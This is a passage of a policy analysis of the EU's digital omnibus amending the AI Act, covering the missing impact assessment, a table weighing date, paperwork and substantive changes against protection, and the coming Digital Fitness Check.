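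The digital omnibus avoided some of these mistakes. The Commission held an open call for evidence and published its staff paper together with the bills. The Ombudsman's finding does not apply directly, because the Commission relied mainly on the claim that the changes were technical, not on urgency. The Ombudsman's broader concern still applies, because in both cases the Commission used a general label to avoid comparing options.

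The Commission has promised to record and explain future exceptions and to publish its analysis within three months of a proposal. It listed four factors for deciding what is urgent, including legal deadlines and "political context creating a need for urgent action". The August 2026 start date would easily have counted as a legal deadline. The political factor is so broad that it hardly limits the Commission, and the organisations that had complained to the Ombudsman made a similar objection. She closed the cases but will check the revised rules when the Commission completes them.

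The lack of an assessment could also make the laws easier to challenge in court. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Court of Justice does not always require a formal assessment, but Parliament and the Council must have enough information to judge whether a law is proportionate. The risk is greater for the data omnibus, which could permanently narrow people's rights to their own data. A court would probably find the AI Act's temporary delay easier to justify.

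### Has protection been reduced?

The word "simplification" covers very different kinds of change. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for Parliament's internal market committee, separates administrative simplification from more substantive changes to safeguards. The Commission's claim is easier to test if changes of date are treated as a third group.

| Kind of change | Main amendments | Effect on protection |
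|---|---|---|
| Date | Later start for the high-risk duties | Lower until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Date | Later cut-off for existing systems | Permanently lower for products sold during the delay |
| Date | Four more months to mark AI content, for existing generators | Lower until 2 December 2026 |
| Paperwork | Simplified documents for smaller companies | Little change if authorities can still check the product |
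| Paperwork | Shorter registration of exempt systems | The public can no longer see the provider's reasons |
| Substance | Weaker AI literacy duty | Lower |
| Substance | Lower maximum fines for small mid-caps | Weaker deterrent |
| Substance | Transfer of machinery to product law | Depends on rules the Commission has yet to write |
| Substance | Wider use of sensitive data to detect bias | Better tests for bias, but greater risk to privacy |
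| Substance | Bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Higher |
| Substance | Investigation powers for the AI Office | Higher if it has enough staff |

The Commission's proposal included changes to both the AI Act's substantive requirements and the systems it covers. The Commission said the proposal changed neither, and so would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights. The proposal would have removed companies' AI literacy duty, which is a substantive requirement. Its later cut-off also exempts many products first sold during the delay.

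The staff paper acknowledges that the new timetable could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but argues that this is proportionate because applying the rules on time might have been unworkable or extremely costly. This is a more candid and better defence than the one in the proposal, because it accepts that the delay has a drawback and tries to justify it. But it treats delaying all the duties or none as the only options, although some duties, such as telling applicants about a screening tool, do not depend on standards.

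Parliament and the Council reversed or softened several of the Commission's cuts and added bans that civil society groups had wanted, so calling the law simply a rollback also goes too far.

### Procedure and the complexity of the result

Some organisations accept the goal of simplification but object to the method. In *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026), the French think tank Renaissance Numérique considers the ambition legitimate but calls what the omnibus method can produce "simplexification". The AI omnibus offers several examples. A manufacturer of machinery with AI must now read the AI Act to see whether its product is high-risk, and the Machinery Regulation and a future delegated act to see what that classification entails. Article 6 of the AI Act has three new paragraphs on what counts as a safety component, and the concessions for small companies depend on whether they have partner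 firms.

Each of these changes has a reason, and some will save particular companies a lot of work. But together they make the law longer and harder to read, so the savings may go mainly to companies that can pay someone to find the concessions that apply to them.

### The Digital Fitness Check and demands for further changes

The Commission has always described the omnibus bills as a first step. The second is the Digital Fitness Check, a review of how the EU's digital laws work in combination. The Commission will map how these laws affect important industries, then look for definitions, procedures and supervisory arrangements that the EU could align. The consultation opened on the day the Commission proposed the omnibus bills and closed on 11 March 2026. This was before Parliament and the Council began to negotiate the AI omnibus, so respondents were commenting on a version of the AI Act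 that has since changed. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, the results may lead to further simplification.

Industry wants to use the review to cut the rules further. In its *Digital Fitness Check*, BDI, the main federation of German industry, calls the omnibus bills "a first necessary step" and asks the Commission to propose further amendments to EU digital law. A separate reform could exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act.

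Meeting some earlier demands would require another delay of the high-risk rules. The telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA, for example, wanted a full year between the standards and the start of the rules. If the Commission cites the last of the main standards in the summer of 2027, the rules would then start in the summer of 2028, more than half a year after the current date for Annex III systems.

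There would be time for such an attempt. The Jacques Delors Centre reports that the Commission plans to adopt the Fitness Check in the first quarter of 2027. According to the staff paper, proposals for further adjustments are expected in the second half of the Commission's term, which ends in 2029. A bill presented at the end of March 2027 would have eight months to pass before the Annex III duties begin. The AI omnibus took about as long, helped by early agreement on the new dates. The Commission does not plan a full evaluation of the AI Act until 2029, so it may have to decide on further changes before it has much experience of how the high-risk rules work.
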